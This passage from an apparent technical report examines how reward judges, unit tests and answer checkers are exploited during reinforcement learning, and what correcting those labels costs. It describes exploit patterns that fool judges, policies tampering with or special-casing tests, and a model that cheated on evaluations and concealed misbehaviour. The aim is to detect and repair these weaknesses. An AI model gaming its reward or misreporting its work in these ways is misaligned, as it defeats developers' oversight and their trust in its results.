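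The researchers then tested ten near-empty responses on five sets of questions. Some were only a space or a punctuation mark, and others were stock openings in various languages. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a mistake.

| Judge | Average false acceptance | Highest false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
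| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A judge's highest false-acceptance rate matters more in training than its average, because a policy needs to find only one response that the judge wrongly accepts. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, looks fairly safe on average but accepted one stock opening on 87% of a set of competition problems.

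Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer empty answers. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy with resistance to such answers, and false acceptance rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model accepted few empty answers, but its verdicts hardly agreed with GPT-4o's, so it was nearly useless as a judge.

Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason in writing and took a majority vote over five attempts. The average false acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter judge, but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter judge. On GSM8K, the smaller judge's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

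These errors may occur because the judge solves the problem, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and doesn't check what the policy wrote. That would fit the high error rates on grade-school problems, which judges can easily solve, and the smaller judge's low rates on competition problems. It would also explain why leaving out the question helped. The larger judge's error rate then fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions.

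Leaving out the question is not a dependable defence, even in mathematics. In Zhao and colleagues' tests without the question, no near-empty response fooled Qwen2.5-7B more than about 22% of the time. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also withheld the question from Qwen2.5-7B but used different instructions and problems, and the model accepted one of the same stock openings on 86% of problems.

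During training, policies can also learn to exploit a judge that has the reference answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the true answer. The policy learned to exploit the judge, and its real performance then collapsed.

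### Repair with added negative examples

Zhao and colleagues repaired the weakness by retraining the judge. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 labelled examples, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. These sentences usually restate the task or describe a plan, so they labelled all 20,000 as incorrect without asking a person or a judge. They made sure none of the sentences matched the ten responses in their test, then trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined data.

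The repaired judges accepted almost none of the near-empty responses, and their ordinary judgement did not get much worse. The smaller judge's kappa with human labels was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, which other researchers had built from the same base model using only the original 160,000 examples.

In the comparison with Multi-sub RM, training on the ordinary examples alone cut average false acceptance from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the added negatives reduced it to 0.1%. The negatives helped mainly by lowering the worst-case rate from 11.5% to 2.9%, since a policy would exploit that kind of remaining weakness.

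InternLM2's fast path worked on the same principle, since once a pattern is known, matching it is enough to label an output. Zhao and colleagues' repair covers only obviously empty answers, and would not teach a judge to notice that 5, 8 and 28 don't add up to 31. In their main experiments, they tested the repaired judges on fixed responses and did not train a policy against them.

### Accuracy and specialised training

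A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, like its size, can be a misleading guide to how well it resists exploitation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* compared a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a verifier made by training that model further. The verifier was more accurate, but a policy exploited it during training and did not exploit the original model.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same starting policies for both judges. The verifier's accuracy was 97.9%, against 93.3% for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original in one. The extra training made the verifier better at comparing real answers but worse at rejecting certain empty ones. It accepted two such responses on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original.

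Specialised training worked far better for xVerify, a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters. It accepted each of 14 exploit patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model 14 times its size, accepted two of the patterns on 69% and 86% of problems. But General-Verifier and the exploited 1.5-billion-parameter verifier were also specialised, so developers can't assume that a specialised verifier will resist exploits.

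Newer general models also vary. Lyu and colleagues audited two that Qwen released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly every pattern but accepted one, a lone symbol, on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

### Which blind spot the policy finds first

A judge may have many blind spots that a policy never discovers. Lyu and colleagues argue that training reinforces a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the combination exposure:

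exposure = responses per step × share that show the pattern × judge's acceptance rate for the pattern

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 3% of them and passes the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 4.6 rewarded responses per step. One that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The policy is likely to exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

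To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges, all of which could see the reference answer. They chose 14 known patterns, such as stray symbols, bare claims that the answer was correct and instructions addressed to the judge. By itself, the policy produced one of these patterns in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so before reinforcement learning the researchers fine-tuned it on examples that included each pattern at a chosen rate.

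Policies came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted this pattern in six runs, and the policy's production rate alone did so in two. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns and arranged for exposure and one of the other two measures to predict different patterns. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six.

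All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. Few honest answers to hard problems earn rewards, so an accepted exploit stands out from the rest of its group. Li and colleagues' audits relied on this effect. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones.

Planting the patterns made the test possible but also artificial. In the main runs, planted responses made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and control runs without them showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In the two-pattern runs, the share was only 3–3.8%. The experiment shows which pattern wins once a policy produces several, but it is much weaker evidence of how often policies produce several naturally.

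Exposure also applies to relabelling, with an extra step. A relabeller's blind spot becomes dangerous if the policy produces a pattern that the relabeller wrongly accepts and the retrained reward model then scores highly. Before each refresh round, developers can sample the current policy, group its high-scoring outputs by pattern and measure how often the relabeller accepts outputs from each group.

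### What happens after developers block a pattern

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change the outcome, because the policy had been exploiting a different pattern.

In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. In one of these runs, it moved to the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, it exploited the pattern with the third-highest exposure instead. The judge had accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's responses in general, so that pattern earned little more reward than an average response and the update barely reinforced it.

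Policies sometimes switched exploits without intervention. Once the first pattern makes up most of a group, it no longer scores above the group's average. A rarer pattern that the judge accepts more often can then become more common, if the policy still produces it. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the judge was more lenient towards the losing pattern, that pattern had replaced the original winner by step 300.

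Baldo and colleagues' counselling policy similarly moved to new patterns after they retrained its reward model. Developers who correct a relabeller's most visible mistake should therefore measure the exposure of the remaining patterns before they resume training. But such an audit covers only patterns someone has thought to list. The fluent wrong answers in Wang's experiment had no common phrase or symbol to search for, so finding them required checking separately whether each answer was right.

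## Unit tests and answer checkers for code and mathematics

Execution checks can catch fluent but wrong answers that judge models accept. They rely on tests that people or other models have to write, and they make errors when those tests are flawed or when policies find ways around them.

### From program to verdict

Programming contests are the simplest case. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system for solving contest problems and includes a problem called Backspace. The program receives two strings and must print YES if someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. For "ababa" and "ba" the answer is YES, and for "ababa" and "bb" it is NO.

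The testing software runs each solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything else. For each test, the software supplies an input and compares what the program prints with the expected output. The solution fails if it gives a wrong output, crashes or exceeds the time and memory limits, which are 2 seconds and 256 megabytes for Backspace. The strings can be 100,000 letters long, so a program that tried every combination of key presses would solve the short examples but run out of time on a long input.

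The expected outputs usually come from a reference solution, a program already known to be correct. Comparing outputs as text is often enough, but some problems have several right answers, such as a set of numbers that can be listed in any order. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) built tests for 26,600 contest problems and needed a special comparison program for about a quarter of the problems.

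### Why relabelling needs new tests

If a set of tests supplied the training reward, every exploited program is a wrong program that passed those tests. All of these programs would pass again if the tests were rerun, so the false acceptance rate would be 100%, however well the tests work on ordinary programs.

Relabelling needs held-out tests that were not used to compute the reward and that the policy has never seen. Any existing tests will work if the reward model learned only from human preferences. If it learned from test results, rerunning the same tests will show where it failed to reproduce those results, but it won't show errors that the tests themselves miss.

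Held-out tests can have the same gaps as the old ones. In the APPS experiment, where two simple tests supplied the reward, a third simple test would probably have caught few of the exploits. Held-out tests also become less useful once they have been used to correct labels, because the policy can learn to exploit their gaps through the retrained reward model, just as it learns to exploit a judge's blind spots. The next refresh round therefore needs different tests.

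### Thin tests accept wrong programs

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The task is to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements, then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. On HumanEval's inputs, the elements happened to come out in the right order, so the program passed. It failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

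The researchers expanded HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per task to 764. They had ChatGPT write some difficult inputs, then automatically made small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The reference solutions supplied the expected outputs. Across 26 models, the share of tasks solved fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Two models that had not outperformed ChatGPT on the original tests did so on the expanded set.

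The AlphaCode researchers had already checked accepted programs by hand. For each set of problems, they picked 50 that their model had apparently solved and read one accepted solution to each.

| Problem set | Tests per problem | Accepted solutions that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | not applicable |
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
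| CodeContests, with added tests | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The 4% figure is based on only two programs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. The improvement also came partly from removing problems with too few tests. Even then, more than two fifths of the accepted solutions were correct but too slow.

These percentages are shares of accepted solutions, which can be high even when the false acceptance rate is low. If only 20 of a policy's 1,000 programs are correct, tests that accept all 20 and 5% of the wrong ones will accept 69 programs, 71% of them wrong. The AlphaCode model made up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, so even a small false acceptance rate could let many wrong programs pass. A policy also makes many attempts during reinforcement learning.

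### Choosing better tests

Adding tests at random helps less than the CodeContests figures might suggest. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) reports that random inputs were poor at separating right programs from wrong ones, even with hundreds of runs. Liu, Xia and colleagues kept only the tests that exposed different faults, which cut their tests per task from 764 to about 16 with little loss of effectiveness.

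He and colleagues explain why random inputs miss slow programs. Suppose a program adds up the distances from every node of a tree to its root by walking each path separately. With 100,000 nodes, this takes roughly a million steps on a typical random tree, because random trees are shallow, but about five billion if the nodes form a single long chain. A random generator is very unlikely to produce that chain, so someone has to write the test deliberately. Such tests matter more for programs written by language models than for those written by people, because slowness accounted for 30% of the models' wrong programs in this study and 15% of the humans'.

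Newer methods therefore generate tests that target particular weaknesses in solutions. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a generator that lists every small input, adds large random inputs and extreme values, and builds structures designed to make slow programs time out. He et al. had a language model write some small inputs directly, then write programs to generate larger ones. For each problem, the model also described several plausible but flawed solutions and wrote generators for inputs that would make them fail.

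Of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed tests using only the directly written inputs, 42% were correct, compared with 79% when the researchers used every kind of input. The extra tests rejected less than 1% more of the correct programs. On the hardest problems, however, 44% of the accepted programs were still wrong, compared with 82% for TACO, an older set of tests.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with each set of tests as the reward. Given ten attempts at each of 105 new problems, the model trained on the new tests solved 64.8%, the one trained on TACO solved 57.1%, and the original model solved 56.2%. With one attempt, the two trained models differed by only two or three problems.

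### Tests written against a particular program

Contestants on some programming sites can "hack" a rival's solution by finding an input that breaks it. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automated this with a language-model agent. Its targets were programs that had passed an existing set of tests but failed the contest's official ones. They differed from reward-hacked outputs only in that nobody had trained a policy to produce them.

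The agent reads the target program, runs small experiments on it and writes an input that should make it fail. A hack counts only if the input obeys the problem's rules, the reference solution handles it correctly and the target fails. The agent never writes the expected output, which avoids one common source of faulty tests. Using DeepSeek V3.2, the agent broke 64.8% of its targets, compared with 23.8% when the model's reasoning was switched off.

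Shi and colleagues then added the successful inputs to the best existing set, CodeContest+, and tested the combined set on programs with known official verdicts. The table gives separate rates for problems with one correct output and problems that need a special comparison program.

| Tests | False acceptance, one right output | False acceptance, special comparison | False rejection, one right output | False rejection, special comparison |
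|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 24% | 22% | 1% | 15% |
| HardTests (He and colleagues) | 21% | 25% | 2% | 13% |
| TACO | 16% | 15% | 4% | 17% |
| CodeContest+ | 14% | 16% | 4% | 3% |
| CodeContest+ with hacks added | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The false acceptance rate of 4% covers all wrong programs, most of which the old tests already rejected. For relabelling, the rate that matters is the one among wrong programs that passed the old tests. The larger set includes the old tests, so any wrong program it accepts must have passed them too. For problems with one right output, the exact false acceptance rates are 14.28% with the old tests and 3.69% with the larger set. The larger set therefore still accepts 3.69/14.28, or about 26%, of the wrong programs that passed the old tests.

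Even 26% may be too optimistic, because the agent wrote its tests against some of these same programs, whereas a policy in training would produce new ones. A developer can run the agent on each suspect program, but in this experiment a single model failed to break at least a third of its targets.

Ordinary programs from strong models contain far fewer hidden faults. When Shi and colleagues rescored DeepSeek V3.2's solutions with stricter tests, its success rate fell only from 83.3% to 81.6%. A developer who tried the new tests only on typical outputs might conclude that they made little difference.

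### Faulty tests reject correct programs

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task contains a problem report from a public project and the project's code before the repair. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while others check that nothing else has broken. The project's developers usually wrote the tests to check one particular repair, so a different but equally good repair can fail.

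OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a version of the benchmark that experts had already screened. The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks.

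In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were not in the description. One task was to write a tool that reads type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it uses. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features outside the description. One description mentioned one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also required repairs to two others.

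The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and faulty tests can make a task difficult. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be about 16%. The audit suggests that a useful way to find faulty tests is to start with those that a capable model keeps failing.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A researcher, working from reports by AI agents that could run the tests, judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Nobody examined the unflagged tasks as closely, so more tasks could be broken.

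These faults included both thin and overly strict tests. The engineers named thin tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, but the agent-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. A missing test may be harder for an agent to notice than one that rejects working code.

Strict tests can also reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly request. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's later releases. If a developer relabelled outputs with such a test, the memorised answer would pass, but a sound repair by a model that had never seen the original would fail. The reward model could then learn to score answers higher for using the project's own names.

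Tests written by language models introduce other mistakes, including wrong expected outputs. *CP-Agent* (2026), which describes a system for solving contest problems, examines 19 cases in which generated tests rejected a correct program. The system weighs test results against other evidence before it discards a program. The faulty tests did no harm, since the system solved 14 of the problems and failed the other five with or without the generated tests. A relabelling process that labels a program "bad" whenever it fails a test, without weighing other evidence, would mislabel correct programs like these.

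Reference solutions can be wrong as well, and Liu, Xia and colleagues found mistakes in HumanEval's. One remedy is to compare the outputs of several solutions. The AlphaCode researchers kept a new test only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output. Another group, He and colleagues, ran up to eight solutions for each problem and required two to agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

### Programs that interfere with the tests

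A policy can also pass tests without solving the problem. It can special-case the tests by writing a program that recognises their inputs and prints stored answers. Held-out tests expose this because the program has no stored answers for new inputs. The policy can also tamper with the tests by editing the test files or making the testing software report success. New tests won't help if the policy can alter them too, so developers need to run them from a clean copy that neither the policy nor its program can change.

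Tampering may be visible in the transcript of the policy's actions even when the final program passes. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether language models could spot it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote realistic transcripts of coding sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them. The final set, TRACE, has 268 transcripts with a hack and 249 without. The hacks include changing tests, targeting particular test cases and raising a time limit instead of making the code faster.

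GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. The 63% is a macro F1 score, which averages performance on hacked and honest transcripts and also penalises false alarms, though Deshpande and colleagues describe it as the share of hacks detected. A macro F1 score can't be converted into a false acceptance rate without more information. Tossing a coin for each transcript in TRACE would score about 50%, and calling every transcript honest would score about 33%.

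Claude Opus 4.5 produced no false positives when it read transcripts one at a time, but it missed many hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it read ten transcripts together. Models in general were better at spotting changes to tests than at spotting hacks they could recognize only by understanding what the user wanted. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the result.

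The models identified the type of hack more accurately when most transcripts in a group were honest. This could be a problem for relabelling, because once a policy consistently uses a hack, most of its recent transcripts will contain it. Developers could add honest transcripts from earlier in training for comparison. Using several models may help less, since the three best gave the same verdict about 91% of the time. All these results come from invented sessions designed to be subtle, and hacks that emerge in training could be easier or harder to detect.

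### When a passing run still needs a judgement

A model's results can depend mostly on how cheating is treated. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

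METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

Counting a reward-hacked run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but discarding such runs left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. The choice is easier for relabelling, because the aim is to discourage the method, whatever the model might have achieved without it. Labelling the run "bad" does this, whereas discarding it leaves the reward model's mistake uncorrected.

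Someone still has to decide what counts as cheating. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. The second part depends on the task's instructions, and METR believes that their wording can affect how often models cheat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis stopped using SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The copied code may be correct, in which case no test of its behaviour can reject it, and detecting the copying requires a record of how the model obtained the code.

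### Matching answers in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tests three programs that use fixed rules to compare final answers with reference answers. One mainly compares text, while the other two can parse mathematical notation and recognise many equivalent forms of an answer. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. This rejection rate reached 22% on a difficult set of mathematics problems and exceeded 40% on general science questions.

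A rule-based checker may not recognise that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, or that 3 hours is 180 minutes. The rules also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved problems with more complicated answers. Rules are much more reliable on simple answers, and in Lyu and colleagues' experiments a rule-based checker matched 195 of 200 hand-checked labels. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based checker matters much more for training when answers are harder to verify.

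A model-based checker can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* used a hybrid in which rules checked each answer first and a small language model rechecked those the rules rejected. A policy trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone, but training took about a quarter longer.

The policy that exploited their further-trained verifier was also trained with such a hybrid. After about 450 training steps, its reward suddenly rose while GPT-4o's assessment of its answers fell. The policy had started submitting either a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish.

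The rules had presumably rejected those answers, since a brace doesn't match a stored number. But the hybrid sends every rejected answer to the model, which can then wrongly accept it. A developer who wants to relabel such exploits should therefore use the rules alone, or let the model reverse a rejection only when the response contains a complete mathematical answer. Either choice will reject some correct answers in unusual forms.

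Another option is a model that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate, because a misleading phrase in the answer can steer the reasoning. When they trained a policy with one such checker, xVerify-3B, the checker's rewards stayed very close to GPT-4o's throughout. This is only one checker, so its resistance to manipulation might also be due to how its developers trained it.

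### Right answers from wrong reasoning

None of these checkers assesses the steps that led to the answer. Suppose a policy simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. It gets 1/4, which is correct, so the checker accepts the answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy more likely to use a method that fails on most fractions.

Guessing causes the same problem, especially when there are few possible answers. If a policy can solve 20% of a set of yes-or-no problems and guesses on the other 80%, it will get about half of those guesses right. The checker then accepts 60% of its answers, and two thirds of those are lucky guesses. Guessing is much less likely to succeed on problems with large or complicated answers.

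These are false acceptances only if the developers want sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. To test the reasoning, they can try the same method on a problem with different numbers, much as they would run a program on new inputs. For example, crossing out the sixes in 26/64 gives 2/4, which is wrong. This check works only for problems that are easy to vary, and it tests whether the policy's method is reliable, not whether each written step is valid. To assess the steps, developers need a formal proof or someone to read them, as Dekoninck and colleagues' judges did.

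### Formal proofs and misstated problems

A formal proof is written in a language with exact rules, such as Lean. A program called a proof checker checks that every step follows from the previous ones. It rejects gaps and lucky guesses, provided that developers stop the policy from adding its own assumptions. This makes it stricter than a human reader, who may skim over a plausible step.

But the checker only confirms the statement it receives, and someone has to translate the original problem into that statement. Suppose a problem concerns numbers between 3 and 5, and the translator mistakenly writes that x is less than 3 and greater than 5. No number meets both conditions, so any claim about such a number is true by the rules of logic, and the checker will accept a proof of it. A policy in training could learn to look for such contradictions because they make any claim easy to prove.

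A translation can also make a true claim false. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3 instead of 2. If the translator overlooks this, the translated statement may be impossible to prove, and the checker will reject every attempt, even from a good policy.

Developers can catch some contradictions in a problem's conditions by trying to prove something absurd from them, such as 0 = 1. A successful proof shows that the problem statement is faulty. If no proof is found, the statement could still be consistent but describe the wrong problem, and detecting that requires someone who understands both the statement and the intended problem.

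Formal methods can also improve tests for code, with a similar limit. *VeriContest* (2026) describes programs that generate test inputs and come with a formal proof that every input obeys the problem's specification. This prevents a test from failing a correct program on an input the program never had to handle. The proof doesn't show that the specification matches the problem's description, and it doesn't cover the expected outputs, which come from running a reference solution.

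### What passing the tests leaves out

A program can pass every test and still be poor work. A login page that pastes whatever the user types into its database query may work for every ordinary name, but an attacker could type a command that exposes the whole database. The tests will miss this unless one of them includes such an attack. Code that repeats the same calculation in ten places will also pass, but the next person to change the calculation may miss one of the copies.

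Developers can check some of these qualities with automatic tools that search for common security faults, measure how complicated code is or look for missing comments. But a policy can exploit these checks too. TRACE includes hacks that flood a program with comments or rearrange it to meet a complexity limit, without making it easier to understand. Readability and good design depend on what the next programmer will need, which is hard to reduce to a test.

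Tests of a program's behaviour also don't check what the policy tells the user about it. A policy may claim to have fixed the cause of a fault when it has only hidden the error message. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour as well as cheating. Logs can confirm or refute some claims, such as that the policy ran the tests, but they can't show whether an explanation leaves out something the user should know.

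Labeling a response "good" whenever its code passes can produce misleading labels if the reward model scores the whole response, including the explanation. If policies that write confident summaries also tend to write working code, the reward model may learn to reward confidence, even when the summary is false. To avoid this, developers can give the reward model only the code, or get a separate label for the explanation from a person or judge model with access to the logs.

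## What a corrected label costs

Published prices for a single label range from a few thousandths of a cent to several dollars, and an expert who spends an hour on one output can cost hundreds. Most of these prices are for material that nobody had optimised to fool a scorer. They also don't reflect how many exploits the labelling catches or what the missed ones cost.

### Published prices

Lee and colleagues made an early comparison using prices from 2023. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, so a person's choice between two summaries cost $0.67, given an average of 304 words to read. GPT-4 charged $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the judge's reasoning 61, and the judge saw each pair in both orders:

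2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06

For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers and GPT-5.2 label German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. The workers' labels for 5,000 comments cost $416, while the model labelled 25,974 comments for $28.

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of judges that assess answers about long documents. The judges could see reference answers and evidence prepared by people.

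| Source | Year | Task | Relabeller | Price per label | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Choose the better of two summaries | Annotation service | $0.67 | Service's standard fee |
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Same | GPT-4 | $0.06 | Two runs with reasoning |
| Wen and colleagues | 2024 | Check an answer about a story | Freelancer | $1.50–3 | Pay for up to 3 minutes |
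| Wen and colleagues | 2024 | Check a program | Student | $1–9 | Pay for up to 10 minutes |
| Hakimi and colleagues | 2026 | Label a short comment | Crowd worker | $0.083 | Pay, platform fee, some repeat labels |
| Hakimi and colleagues | 2026 | Same | GPT-5.2 | $0.001 | Model use |
| Feng and colleagues | 2026 | Match an answer to a reference | Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.004 | Model use |
| Feng and colleagues | 2026 | Same | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.00005 | Model use |
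| Feng and colleagues | 2026 | Check the facts behind an answer | Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.032 | Model use |

None of these prices includes the work of designing the task, which can greatly affect the labels. In a pilot for the TikTok study, people who answered a single broad question about each comment hardly agreed (kappa 0.175), so the researchers split it into two. The choice of question also affected GPT-5.2, which labelled 30.2% of comments hostile with the broad question but 21.8% with the two narrower ones.

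The prices from Wen and colleagues also exclude the cost of training raters and checking their skills. A code rater who claimed full confidence earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. If all of them had claimed full confidence, a verdict on the trained model's programs would have cost about $5.34 on average, given their error rate of 45.7%.

That pay scheme made the confidence ratings less useful. Raters with more than a one-in-six chance of being right earned the most on average by claiming full confidence, because a moderately confident verdict paid only $4 if correct and $2 if wrong. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from answering "unsure", and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities. A developer who wants to know which labels to recheck would need a scheme that rewards raters for reporting their doubts honestly.

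### Why exploited outputs cost more to check

Hakimi and colleagues paid six workers for a total of 26 hours. Some comments received three or six labels, so the workers made 8,150 judgements, or one every 11 to 12 seconds. The typical comment was 14 words long. Contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study took about 50 minutes to review a piece of code, roughly 260 times as long as the workers took to judge a comment.

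Harder material also requires people who charge more. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a page compiled from job listings, gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026 and a typical range of $35 to $150. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories, pays an average of $111 an hour and advertises up to $250 for doctors, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

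The table combines these rates with the time each check took.

| Time per output | At $50 an hour | At $111 an hour | At $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 seconds (short comment) | $0.16 | $0.35 | $1.28 |
| 3 minutes (answer about a story) | $2.50 | $5.55 | $20 |
| 9.3 minutes (contest program) | $7.75 | $17 | $62 |
| 50 minutes (code review) | $42 | $93 | $333 |

Advertised rates are a rough guide to what a developer pays. For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists rates from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Some workers earn much less than the advertised rates, and developers may also have to pay the platform. In the TikTok study, the platform charged a fee equal to a third of the workers' pay.

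Even the longer times may be too short for exploited outputs, which can show fewer obvious signs of error. Wen and colleagues' readers would have needed perhaps 15 minutes to read the whole passage, which at $50 an hour would raise the cost from $2.50 to $12.50.

Judge models become more expensive for similar reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about eight times as much per question when it checked the supporting facts as when it only matched the final answer. A judge that solves the problem first, as in Zhou's experiment, has to write more tokens, and developers pay for each one. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives a price of $15 per million tokens written by Grok 4, an older xAI model. At that price, 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost 1.5 cents and an investigation of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50.

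Paying more for a judge does not guarantee better labels. Feng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human ones on three tasks. Qwen3.6-Plus agreed with people most often on two of them. It cost less than a quarter as much as Claude Opus 4.7 on one and about a fifteenth as much on the other. On answer matching, all five judges were 96–97% accurate, and the best and worst differed by about two of the 150 answers. But these were ordinary answers, so the comparison may not show which judge would catch the most exploits.

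Developers can also save money by putting several items in one prompt, but this can make the judge less accurate. When Qwen3.6-Plus checked facts this way, the price per question fell by 28%, from $0.0021 to $0.0015, and the model's kappa with human labels fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Feng and colleagues suspect that items in the same prompt interfere with one another.

### Writing tests and running them

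An execution check costs very little to run. A contest problem with 200 tests and a two-second limit on each needs less than seven minutes of processor time, even for the slowest program that passes. At ordinary cloud prices, that is about a cent or less. Most of the expense comes from writing and auditing the tests, and developers can spread it over every output the tests label:

cost per label = F / N + m

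F is the fixed cost of the tests, N is the number of outputs they label before developers replace the tests, and m is the cost of running the tests once.

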